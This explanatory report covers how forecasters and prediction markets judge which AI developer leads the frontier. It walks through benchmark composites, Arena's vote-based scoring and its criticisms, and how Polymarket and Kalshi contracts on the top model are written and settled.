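# Forecasting which AI developer leads the frontier, and how ceilings, slowdowns and regulation would change the odds

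## What it means to lead the frontier

Forecasts of AI leadership estimate the probability that a given company will have the best artificial intelligence model at some later date. Research panels, investors and traders all make such forecasts. Traders exchanged about $1.95 million of contracts on the question for November 2026 alone, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026). The models are large language models, programs that write text and computer code and increasingly carry out long tasks with software tools. No single test settles which model is best.

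The frontier is the set of the most capable AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that builds them. Three American companies hold most of the top places. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has GPT-6.2 Astra as its strongest released model in early December 2026 and also offers the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Anthropic sells the Claude models, of which Fable 5.2 is the strongest and Opus 5.5 is the everyday choice. Google's Gemini 4 family consists of Carbon, Argon and Neon. Meta (Muse Wonder) and xAI (Grok 4.7, which some leaderboards list under the name SpaceXAI) rank slightly lower. The main Chinese developers are Moonshot (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Z.ai (GLM), Tencent, Baidu and Xiaomi. Proprietary models stay on their owners' servers, but many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model,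 so anyone with enough hardware can run it.

### From training to a score

In *AI*, the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) describes the first stage of training as a guessing game. The developer shows the program the start of a passage, has it guess the next word, and adjusts its weights so that it gives the right word a higher probability. The developer repeats this across an enormous amount of text and code. Further training teaches the resulting base model to follow instructions, work through a problem before answering, and use tools.

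Releasing a model means letting outsiders use it, in an app or through a paid connection that other software can call. Developers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Frontier models usually have effort settings, such as "high", "xhigh" and "max", that control how much the model reasons before it answers, and higher settings cost more.

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a marking rule, and a model's score shows how much it got right. Scores are hard to compare when test conditions differ. At the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, OpenAI reported a lead of 5.5 percentage points over Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work. But according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model, and the two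 models ran at different effort settings. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a similar problem with the two companies' September models, because the companies had run few tests under identical conditions. Forecasters therefore rely on outside organisations that compare everyone's models by one procedure.

A developer leads the frontier if it ranks first on a stated measure at a stated time. The measure has to be stated because several are in use, and they don't all rank the same company first. A follower's lag is the number of months it takes to match what the leader could already do.

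### What users prefer

Arena is a public website where people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they like better; the site turns the votes into a score for each model. In the week of 23 to 29 November, IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) had Google in the top three places on the text board: Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,527, give or take 10, Argon at 1,520 and Neon at 1,512, level with Meta's Muse Wonder. Claude Fable 5.2 came eighth. OpenAI had no model in the top ten. (DeFi Rate gives Carbon 1,539 on 24 November. The gap probably comes from a correction for length and formatting that the betting contracts leave out. The top three are the same either way.)

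Votes of this kind cover whatever people happen to ask, which no exam-writer could plan for. But IT之家 warns its readers that the scores reflect users' preferences and are not an absolute test of ability. A voter can tell at once which of two answers reads better, but may not be able to tell which of two long proofs is correct.

Even on Arena, no single model leads every board. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 lead the web development board, where voters see working pages, with scores of 1,822 and 1,820, and Carbon is fourth. *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 is first and Carbon fourth on Arena's index of agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps.

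### Many benchmarks in one number

A single benchmark wears out. Once the leading models score near full marks it can no longer separate them, and a new test has no results for old models. The research organisation Epoch AI built its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) around this problem. The index draws on 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI works out how hard each one is relative to the others by looking at models that took several of them. In simplified form, the fit looks like this:

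expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and k is the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The curve flattens when C is far above D, so success on another easy benchmark barely raises the estimate of C, while success on a hard one raises it a lot.

A single number makes sense only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. They do up to a point, since Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks (0.79 between tests of the same kind and 0.68 between tests of different kinds). The remaining differences between tests can decide who is ahead. The first GPT-6 Astra topped the index in September with 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, because of its results in mathematics. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by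 167 to 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

The values are meaningful only relative to one another, and Epoch AI likens them to IQ test results. Frontier models have gained roughly 15 points a year since April 2024, so a two-point difference amounts to about seven weeks of progress.

Parekh's scoreboard of 26 November has OpenAI and Anthropic level at about 174 on the ECI. Hong (2026), who works at Epoch, confirms in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that those two models top the index. She also tried them and four others on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none of the six met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. A model can therefore lead the index without being good enough for a job. The rise from 166 to 174 in under three months should also be read with caution, because Epoch has meanwhile moved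 the index to a new statistical model and the two figures may not be on quite the same scale. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, credits the new model with better-justified error margins.

The other widely quoted composite is the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and publishes the results. Its fifth version combines nine evaluations. Carbon took first place on 28 October with 59 points, one point ahead of Opus 5.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which scored 65 according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra then entered in second place, five points above its predecessor. That puts Astra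 at about 62, with Carbon at 60.

So Anthropic leads this index outright, while it shares first place on Epoch's. Its three-point lead depends on running Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, where it scores 65. One setting lower, the top models all tie at 62, as the blogger thezvi points out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

The choice of tests can change the size of a lead just as much. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* describes how Artificial Analysis issued three versions of its index in about a week in September. Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61 on the first version. Its lead shrank to 57 to 55 on the second, which dropped a worn-out science test and added new ones. The two models tied at 53 on the third.

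Refusals can also affect rankings. On GDPx, a set of 206 difficult work tasks run by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Opus 5.5 came first with 12%, Carbon second and GPT-6 Astra third. When the tasks on cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment are excluded, GPT-6 Astra moves to first. Playtech's *Google dă lovitura cu Gemini 4 Carbon* attributes this partly to some developers having their models refuse risky requests. A refusal earns no marks, so a low score may reflect a safety decision rather than a lack of skill.

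Composite scores, unlike votes, can be used to measure how far behind a follower is in time. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, uses one fixed early version of an Artificial Analysis index. For each open-weight model, he counts how long before its release a proprietary model had already reached its score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old, so its lag was about two months. The lag was 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, and most lags fall between two and six months, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026). If the lag is counted to the current date instead of the follower's release, it grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and Fable 5.1 was 93 days old.

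### Models that outsiders cannot use

All these measures need a model that someone outside the company can test, and the best testable model may not be the best in existence. Companies release models in stages. When Carbon topped the Intelligence Index in October, Google had given access only to selected users, starting with cyber defenders, as Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reported. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes how Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms: Fable 5.2, with strong safeguards, to every paying subscriber, and Mythos 5.2 to organisations that pass its verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

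Companies also have models they keep entirely to themselves, and in late November OpenAI gave a rare look at one. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to each word that actually came next, averaged over the text. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. Reading the values off OpenAI's chart, Parekh puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at 0.91, GPT-6 Astra at 0.78, GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.76 and an unreleased internal model near 0.73. Judging by these approximate readings, the gap between OpenAI's best released model and its best unreleased one is at least as large as the gap between its last two flagships.

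Outsiders cannot tell whether that puts OpenAI in front. Each company computes perplexity on its own data, so OpenAI's numbers cannot be compared with Google's or Anthropic's, and they leave out whatever a model gains by reasoning before it answers. A company that holds a model back still has its capability, but the model does not appear on the leaderboard. Leadership in unreleased models may matter most for what AI will do next, but it is also the hardest kind to forecast, because there is no public result to check a forecast against.

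### Money and usage

Customers' spending reflects much that tests leave out, such as reliability, speed, price and habit. Anthropic leads OpenAI in revenue, at an annualised $81 billion against about $70 billion in Parekh's figures. Their valuations are close, at about $1.2 trillion and $1.25 trillion. OpenAI has a very large audience, with more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, according to Chinaz's *AI日报* (2026).

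On OpenRouter, a platform through which users reach many companies' models, the leader depends on the measure. HeadTopics' *「Gemini 4 Neon」が好調なGoogleがAIモデルへの支出額でAnthropicを抜きOpenRouterで首位に* (2026) reports that Google recently passed Anthropic in daily spending for the first time in 2026. By tokens processed, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has been first for six weeks running, and in the last week of November it handled more than the other eight listed models together, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%，DeepSeek單款模型達100萬億Token創新高*. Price explains much of that, since the DeepSeek model costs $0.60 per million output tokens and Fable 5.2 costs $40. OpenRouter's figures also leave out what customers buy directly from developers.

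Heavy users do not always pick the top scorer either. On 4 December, thezvi called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model in *AI #197* but said he was still mostly using Claude Opus 5.5.

### One measure at one time

These were the latest standings in early December 2026:

| Measure | First place | Next | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' votes, Arena text board | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google), 1,527 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google), 1,520 | 23–29 Nov | IT之家 |
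| Users' votes, Arena web development | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), 1,822 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), 1,820 | 23–29 Nov | IT之家 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI), about 174 | – | 26 Nov | Parekh |
| Intelligence Index | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | GPT-6.2 Astra, about 62 | 17 Nov | Artificial Analysis, PYMNTS |
| Best unreleased model | Unknown | Unknown | – | – |
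| Annualised revenue, Anthropic and OpenAI only | Anthropic, $81 billion | OpenAI, about $70 billion | 26 Nov | Parekh |
| Tokens per week on OpenRouter | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (1017), 100 trillion | Tencent Hy4 Flash, 26.6 trillion | 23–29 Nov | etnet |

People mostly use event contracts to bet on which developer leads. These are tradable claims that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone who buys at 66 cents breaks even over many such bets if the event happens 66% of the time, so traders treat the price as the event's implied probability.

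A forecast of who leads the frontier is a forecast about one measure at one time. On 24 November, Polymarket prices implied a 97.25% chance that Google would have the best model at the end of the month and a 1.45% chance that Anthropic would, according to DeFi Rate. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was then first on the Intelligence Index and joint first on Epoch's index. Anthropic's odds were low because the contract pays according to Arena's text leaderboard at a fixed hour, and Fable 5.2 was well down that leaderboard.

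## How Arena ranks the models

The main contracts pay out based on Arena's text board, so forecasting them means forecasting a score that Arena calculates from users' votes. Arena started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. On 22 November 2026, its text board covered 427 models and 9.24 million votes, according to Arena (2026).

### From votes to scores

After a visitor votes for one of two unnamed models or declares a tie, the site reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the reveal count towards the rankings. Votes from the side-by-side mode, in which users pick the two models themselves, don't count.

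Since May 2026 Arena has also counted votes from ordinary chats, in which a user talks to a single model. It turns a tenth of these chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that users in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if a model from the same developer had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the scores.

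A plain win percentage would make a poor ranking, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look better than it is. Arena instead uses a method that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor one number for its strength, and the difference between two numbers determines the chance that one beats the other. On Arena's scale:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

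A and B are the two models' scores. Equal scores give each model a 50% chance of winning. A 100-point lead gives the stronger model a 64% chance, and a 400-point lead gives it a 91% chance.

On 24 November, Gemini 4 Carbon had a score of 1,539 on the version of the board that the contracts use, and the next model had 1,528. The exponent is then (1,528 − 1,539)/400 = −0.0275. Ten to that power is about 0.939, and 1/(1 + 0.939) is about 0.516, so the leading model would win about 51.6% of its comparisons with the runner-up.

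Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe how Arena calculates scores from votes. Each comparison becomes a row of data with +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for every other model. The result is 1 if the left-hand model won and 0 if it lost. A logistic regression then finds the model strengths that make the recorded results most probable. The difference between two models' strengths is the natural logarithm of the odds that the first beats the second, and one unit of strength equals about 174 points on the published scale. A score such as 1,500 is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores.

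Arena can score two models on the same scale without comparing them directly, as long as common opponents connect them. This assumes that one number per model is enough, so if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A should tend to beat C. In practice, the order depends on what people ask. In the category for software and IT requests, Arena (2026) had Carbon only one point ahead of the next model, at 1,549 to 1,548. The overall score averages over whatever mix of requests visitors to the site make.

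### Margins of error and shared ranks

The votes are a sample, so every score has a margin of error. The example included with *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's public ranking code, computes 95% confidence intervals. If Arena repeatedly collected new sets of votes, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the model's true score.

More votes make the interval narrower. On a copy of the board from 27 October 2026, a model with 823 votes had a margin of ±21 points, one with about 10,000 votes had ±7, and one with about 71,000 had ±4. A model that has just taken first place is usually new, so its margin tends to be wide. If two models played only each other and one won 51.6% of the time, it would take about 3,800 votes to distinguish that win rate from 50% at the 95% level.

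Arena turns the intervals into a best and a worst possible rank for each model:

best rank = 1 + the number of models whose lower limit is above this model's upper limit

worst rank = 1 + the number of models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit

The best rank is the figure known as Rank (UB), for "upper bound". The top of the October board, with style control off, shows how it works:

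| Position | Developer | Score | Interval | Votes | Best to worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1,526 ± 7 | 1,519–1,533 | 10,083 | 1–2 |
| 2 | Anthropic | 1,516 ± 7 | 1,509–1,523 | 10,322 | 1–4 |
| 3 | Anthropic | 1,513 ± 6 | 1,507–1,519 | 16,343 | 2–6 |
| 4 | Anthropic | 1,508 ± 5 | 1,503–1,513 | 34,526 | 2–7 |

The second model's upper limit of 1,523 was above the leader's lower limit of 1,519, so no model was clearly ahead of it and its Rank (UB) was 1. The two models therefore shared first place by Rank (UB), although the Google model had the higher score. Arena now also prints a raw rank, which sorts the models by score and never produces a tie. Contracts need tie-break rules because a board can have one leader or two, depending on which column is used.

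Two models' intervals can overlap even when one model is probably better. Two independent margins of ±7 combine to a margin of about ±10 on the difference, since the square root of 7² + 7² is 9.9. The October gap was 10 points, at the edge of statistical significance, so the Google model was probably stronger even though the two tied on Rank (UB).

### Style control

People tend to like long, neatly formatted answers, and a developer can make answers longer without making them more correct. LMSYS (2024), the research group that ran the site at the time, introduced an adjustment for this in August 2024. Style control adds a term for presentation to the regression:

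log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ × (difference in style)

The regression estimates the models' strengths and γ, the effect of style, from the same votes. If longer answers win more often whichever model writes them, γ accounts for that advantage and the strengths exclude it. Li and colleagues used four style features: the length of the answer and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For length, they divide the difference between the two answers' token counts by their sum. A 20-token gap therefore gives about 0.02 when the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 40 and 20.

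Length mattered far more than the other three. After the adjustment, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most frontier models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

The correction can also remove too much. Li and colleagues note that their analysis is observational and that length may correlate with quality. An answer that works through a problem step by step is longer and may also be more accurate, and the regression cannot fully separate the effect of length from that of accuracy.

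The main contracts use scores without style control, but the default board appears to apply it. On 22 November the default board had Carbon 7 points ahead, and two days later the gap without style control was 11 points. A forecaster who checks the wrong version can misjudge the size of a lead and, in a closer race, could pick the wrong leader.

### Getting onto the board

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* restricts the board to developers' own foundation models that are generally available to the public worldwide. A model qualifies if its weights are open, if anyone can pay to connect software to it, or if it runs in a public service such as ChatGPT. The April 2026 version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), did not yet require worldwide availability. Under the current wording, a model sold only to verified organisations, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5.2,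 would not seem to be eligible for the board, and therefore for first place, however capable it is.

Once a public model enters testing, the developer cannot stop the process. Arena publishes the score when the rating is stable, which takes at least 1,000 votes and usually more. The developer must keep the model's paid connection open for at least 30 days after launch, or Arena removes the model.

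Arena may also publish a preliminary score before a model's official release if the developer lets visitors chat with the model on Arena, publicly promises a general release within two weeks, and confirms in writing that the released model will be identical.

The time between a model's release and its score varies a lot. Arena added Claude Fable 5.1 to the text board on 2 September 2026, one day after its release. It added GPT-6 Astra to the web development board on 5 September but not to the text board until 11 September. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the agent board by 13 July but not on the text board until 31 July. A strong model released in the last week of a month may therefore have no text score when that month's contract settles.

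Developers can also test unreleased models under code names. Arena gives them the results privately, and they can test several variants and withdraw any of them. Most criticism of Arena concerns this practice.

### The Llama 4 case

In early April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, and its Maverick model entered the board in second place. The press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* recounts that users were confused because they found Maverick weaker than models ranked below it. The version on the board was an experimental one that differed from the version Meta released to the public.

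In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental model "to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could judge the answers themselves. It also added the public version of Maverick to the leaderboard and tightened its policy. That version ranked 260th in November 2026, although much of its distance from the top is due to a year and a half of newer models.

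Meta showed that a developer could tune a version of its model to Arena voters' preferences and have it rank higher than its ordinary product. Arena now requires early-release models to be identical to the released ones, so a developer can't use a separate version this way. It can still tune the model it releases to voters' preferences.

### The best of many variants

Later that month researchers from Cohere, which had its own models on the board, and several universities published a much broader criticism, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). They combined data on about 2 million comparisons, 243 models and 42 developers, and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the run-up to Llama 4 and that Google had 10 private models on the site between January and March 2025. Meta's total was 43 when the separate board for images was included. The researchers found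 no private tests by academic laboratories.

Testing many variants and publishing only the best one raises the expected score even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose a company submits ten identical copies of a model. Each measured score is the true score plus a random error, and the highest of the ten will nearly always be one with a positive error. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

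expected best score = true score + c × σ

where c is 0.56 for two copies, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. On the October board a model with about 3,400 votes had a margin of ±10, which corresponds to a σ of about 5. Two copies would then gain about 3 points, ten copies 8 and fifty copies 11. Carbon's lead on the default board in late November was 7.

Real variants also differ in quality, which makes the gain larger. As new votes come in, the part of the gain due to luck disappears and only the part due to quality remains. If the true differences between variants are as large as the measurement errors, about half of the gain is due to quality.

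Singh and colleagues tested this on the live site. They submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling Arena, and the copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Their simulations don't settle the size of the effect, because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another.

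The paper's other main complaint is that Arena shows some developers' models far more often than others. Individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the maximum for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. Developers whose models appear more often receive more user requests, which are useful for training. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in one model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena-style requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. They also counted 205 models that Arena had effectively retired without notice, compared with 47 on its official list of retired models. Most of the 205 were open.

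### Arena's reply and its changes

Arena rejected most of this. It said that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. Arena had helped Cohere test nine variants. It also pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 items and uses a language model as the judge, so the training result may not hold for human voters.

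Some of the disagreement is about what counts as an open model. Arena objected that open models made up 40.9% of its board, not 8.8%. But the paper counts fully open-source models (8.9% of the data) separately from models with only open weights (29.7%), and together they make up 38.6%.

The more important dispute is over the size of the selection effect. Arena said that the researchers had chosen the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. This is close to the figure calculated above for fifty identical copies, so Arena's estimate seems to measure only luck. It excludes gains from real differences between variants, which Arena considers legitimate because they help a company find its best model.

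Arena replied that the gap between the twin Aya models is ordinary noise because their intervals overlap. That is correct but doesn't answer the objection, because a developer that can pick the higher of two scores benefits from this noise until enough new votes come in. That temporary advantage may be enough to decide a contract that settles on a fixed date. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Cohere competes on the board and Arena earns money by selling evaluations to developers.

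In September 2025, Arena introduced a "preliminary" tag for scores that include votes from anonymous testing. The tag stays until enough new votes have arrived. Arena also now keeps a public list of retired models. Its September 2025 policy still gave more comparisons to high-scoring models and models with uncertain scores, but the current policy describes each model's chances of appearing as "typically uniform", with some adjustments. When some models appear more often than others, the regression reweights the votes to compensate.

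Singh and colleagues also asked Arena to publish every variant's score and to cap private testing, for example at three variants at a time. The current policy contains neither rule, so developers can still gain an advantage by testing many variants and picking the best, though that advantage is smaller and easier to spot than in early 2025.

### What can decide first place

Near the top of the board, models many places apart can be almost equally popular with voters. On 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth on the default board but only 25 points behind Carbon. By the Bradley–Terry formula, Carbon would win about 54% of their comparisons. Anthropic could close much of that gap by making Claude's answers slightly more appealing to voters, without making the model better at difficult work. A big improvement on hard technical problems might barely change its score, because few voters ask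 about them.

Scores also change when no developer releases a new model. On 18 November, Arena (2026) showed Carbon 5 points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon, and four days and about 50,000 votes later the lead was 7. A two-point change won't displace a leader with a large margin, but it can reverse the order of two models that are one point apart. Changes in method can have the same effect. In May, when Arena began to count votes from ordinary chats, it warned that scores might shift slightly while it added two months of older votes.

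These small movements matter less for a company with several models near the top than for a single model. Google held the first three places on 22 November, so it would still have been first if Carbon had slipped behind Argon. The nearest rival, Meta's Muse Wonder, was 15 points behind Carbon.

A new release can overturn a lead much faster. On 14 November 2024, an experimental Gemini model took first place. A new version of ChatGPT-4o replaced it on 20 November, and another experimental Gemini model put Google back in front the next day. Singh and colleagues think a developer is unlikely to reach the top twice in a week without testing several variants at once. A company with finished variants in reserve can respond to a rival within a day, and forecasters can't tell from the public scores how many it has.

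## How the contracts are written, settled and priced

Most bets on the leading model go through two exchanges, Polymarket and Kalshi. *Are Prediction Markets Doomed to Fail?* (Burch, 2026) says that their members trade with one another and that both exchanges take a small fee on each contract. Both settle their main AI markets on the same Arena board, but they can pay out differently on the same day. Polymarket's monthly contracts are on companies while Kalshi's are on single models, and the exchanges check the board two hours apart.

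### Company contracts and named-model contracts

On Polymarket, a Google contract pays $1 if any eligible Google model is first on Arena's board at noon Eastern time on the last day of the month. The current rules sort models by the board's Rank column and then by score, including decimals the board doesn't display. If two companies are still tied, the one whose name comes first alphabetically wins. In the December market, models marked "AutoEval" don't count, according to DeFi Rate.

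A Kalshi contract names one entry on the board. Kalshi's terms, *TOPMODEL*, set the check at 10 a.m. Eastern time and rank the models by Rank (UB). A tie goes to the model with the higher score, then more votes, then the earlier release date. If a model is renamed, the contract still applies to it. Revisions that Arena makes after the check don't count.

One model can have more than one entry on the board. Arena lists Claude Opus 4.6 in a plain version and a "thinking" version that reasons before it answers. The plain version won Kalshi's market in February 2026 and the thinking version won the next four, so a trader who picked the right model in March could still have lost by picking the wrong version.

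The two kinds of contract are related by simple addition:

P(Google first) = P(Carbon first) + P(Argon first) + P(Neon first) + P(any other Google model first)

Kalshi may have no contract for the last term, so adding up the Google models it lists gives at most a lower limit for the company. A missing contract also adds risk for anyone trying to profit from a price difference between the exchanges. A trader who buys Carbon on Kalshi and bets against Google on Polymarket loses both bets if Argon, another Google model, finishes first.

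In late January 2026, Kalshi had one market for the month's best model and another for the month's best company. The favourites, gemini-3-pro and Gemini, both stood at 97%. Kalshi's year-end 2026 market also pays by company and uses the same tie-breaks as the model contracts, according to *Best AI at the end of 2026?*, a page where the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare shows Kalshi's prices.

### Whether rank or score decides

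Polymarket used to rank by score alone. Its October 2025 rules, as copied in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?*, used the "Arena Score" column and broke ties alphabetically. Orrery's *Will Google have the best AI model at the end of April* has nearly the same rule for April 2026.

The June 2026 contract is less clear. A copy of its rules from March orders models by score, while a copy from 20 May, Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of June?*, orders them by rank and then by score. Polymarket probably changed the rules between those dates while the market was open, although a second listing under the same title would also explain the difference. No known official notice confirms either explanation.

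The change could hardly have affected who won. The model with the highest score always has a Rank (UB) of 1, because a rival could lower its rank only if the rival's lower limit were above the model's upper limit, and such a rival would have a higher score. If several models share rank 1, the tie-break picks the one with the highest score. Polymarket's old and new rules and Kalshi's rule therefore all pick the same model unless the top two scores are equal.

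The rules differ when two models show the same rounded score. Suppose a Google model has 1,520.3 points and an Anthropic model has 1,519.8, so the board shows 1,520 for both. Under Polymarket's current rules, Google would win because decimals count. Its older rules didn't mention decimals, so Anthropic could have won on alphabetical order. Kalshi's terms don't mention decimals either. If Kalshi went by the displayed score, the model with more votes would win, and that would usually be the older one.

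The contracts also have rules for when the leaderboard is offline. Polymarket waits and uses the first check after the leaderboard returns. If Arena closed for good, the year-end contract would settle on another source, according to Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*. DeFi Rate reports that the December contract would instead pay "Other". Kalshi's terms let the exchange determine the payouts under its rulebook.

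### Other contracts on the same board

Some contracts pay if a company reaches first place on any day before a deadline. Under the terms in Kalshi's *TOPAI*, the exchange checks the board every morning, and a tie for first place doesn't count. This is much stricter than the month-end test, which breaks ties by score. On the October 2026 board described earlier, Google's top model shared a Rank (UB) of 1 with an Anthropic model, so a month-end contract on Google would have paid but an any-day contract would not. Read literally, the terms would also prevent payment if the tied models were a single company's two best.

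Traders give companies better odds of having the top model at some point in the year than of having it at the end. In late January, Kalshi traders gave xAI a 65% chance of having the top model at some point in 2026 and a 24% chance of having it at the end, according to Solflare. In early April, they gave OpenAI a 57% chance of having it at some point in the year, according to Solflare's *Which companies will have a top-ranked AI model this year?*, and a 15% chance of having it at the end.

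Any-day prices can add up to more than 100% because several companies can win, and their sum is an estimate of how many will. The prices for the fourteen companies in Polymarket's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31?* added up to 250%, which implies that two or three would reach first place. That is probably too high. Only $14,247 had been traded in the whole market, and Alibaba's contract showed a 9% chance although nobody had traded it.

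Accrue's *Which company has second best AI model end of November?* gives the 2025 rule for second-place contracts, under which the owner of the model with the second-highest score wins, even if the same company also owns the top model. Google's three Gemini 4 models held the top three places in late November 2026, so Google would have won first, second and third place under this kind of wording. Polymarket has also run third-place markets, and Accrue's *Will Google have the third-best AI model at the end of February* records that Google won the one for February 2026.

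Another market, in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December? (Style Control On)*, used the default leaderboard instead. Kalshi has a contract on which company first reaches a score of 1,550. In Solflare's *Which AI will be the first to hit 1550 on Text Arena?*, Claude had 38%, ChatGPT 11% and Gemini 8%. The other 43% covers every other company and the possibility that no model reaches that score before 2027. A change in Arena's method could also raise a model's score above 1,550 or keep it below.

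### The monthly record

DeFi Rate compiled these results and volumes from the two exchanges' own data feeds:

| Month | Polymarket winner | Polymarket volume | Kalshi winner | Kalshi volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2025 | Google | $7.50m | gemini-2.5-pro | $0.29m |
| Sep 2025 | Google | $2.92m | gemini-2.5-pro | $0.09m |
| Oct 2025 | Google | $4.66m | gemini-2.5-pro | $0.28m |
| Nov 2025 | Google | $7.48m | gemini-3-pro | $0.81m |
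| Dec 2025 | Google | $36.33m | gemini-3-pro | $0.47m |
| Jan 2026 | Google | $28.97m | gemini-3-pro | $1.54m |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic | $22.46m | claude-opus-4-6 | $3.23m |
| Mar 2026 | Anthropic | $16.22m | claude-opus-4-6-thinking | $0.56m |
| Apr 2026 | Anthropic | $21.09m | claude-opus-4-6-thinking | $1.41m |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $11.88m | claude-opus-4-6-thinking | $0.90m |
| Jun 2026 | Anthropic | $22.32m | claude-opus-4-6-thinking | $0.06m |
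| Jul 2026 | Anthropic | $8.23m | No listed model | $1.69m |
| Aug 2026 | Anthropic | $3.27m | claude-opus-5-max | $0.16m |
| Sep 2026 | Anthropic | $4.24m | No listed model | $0.25m |
| Oct 2026 | Google | $4.24m | No listed model | $0.10m |
| Nov 2026 | Unconfirmed; Google at 97.25% on 24 Nov | $1.95m for both exchanges | Unconfirmed | – |

Google almost certainly won November as well, since it still held the top three places in the last week of the month.

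Copies of Polymarket's pages agree with the table where they overlap. The October 2025 market settled in Google's favor on a volume of $4.7 million, and Accrue's *Will Google have the best AI model at the end of February* shows that Google's contract for February 2026 settled No.

Over the fifteen settled months, Polymarket's volume totalled about $202 million and Kalshi's about $12 million. Polymarket's monthly volume has fallen by 88% from its peak in December 2025. The exchanges may count volume differently, and a large total can include a lot of money that didn't go into judging the favourite. In October 2025, for example, Polymarket's volume was $1.1 million on the Microsoft contract, which lost, and $417,000 on the Google contract.

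### October 2026

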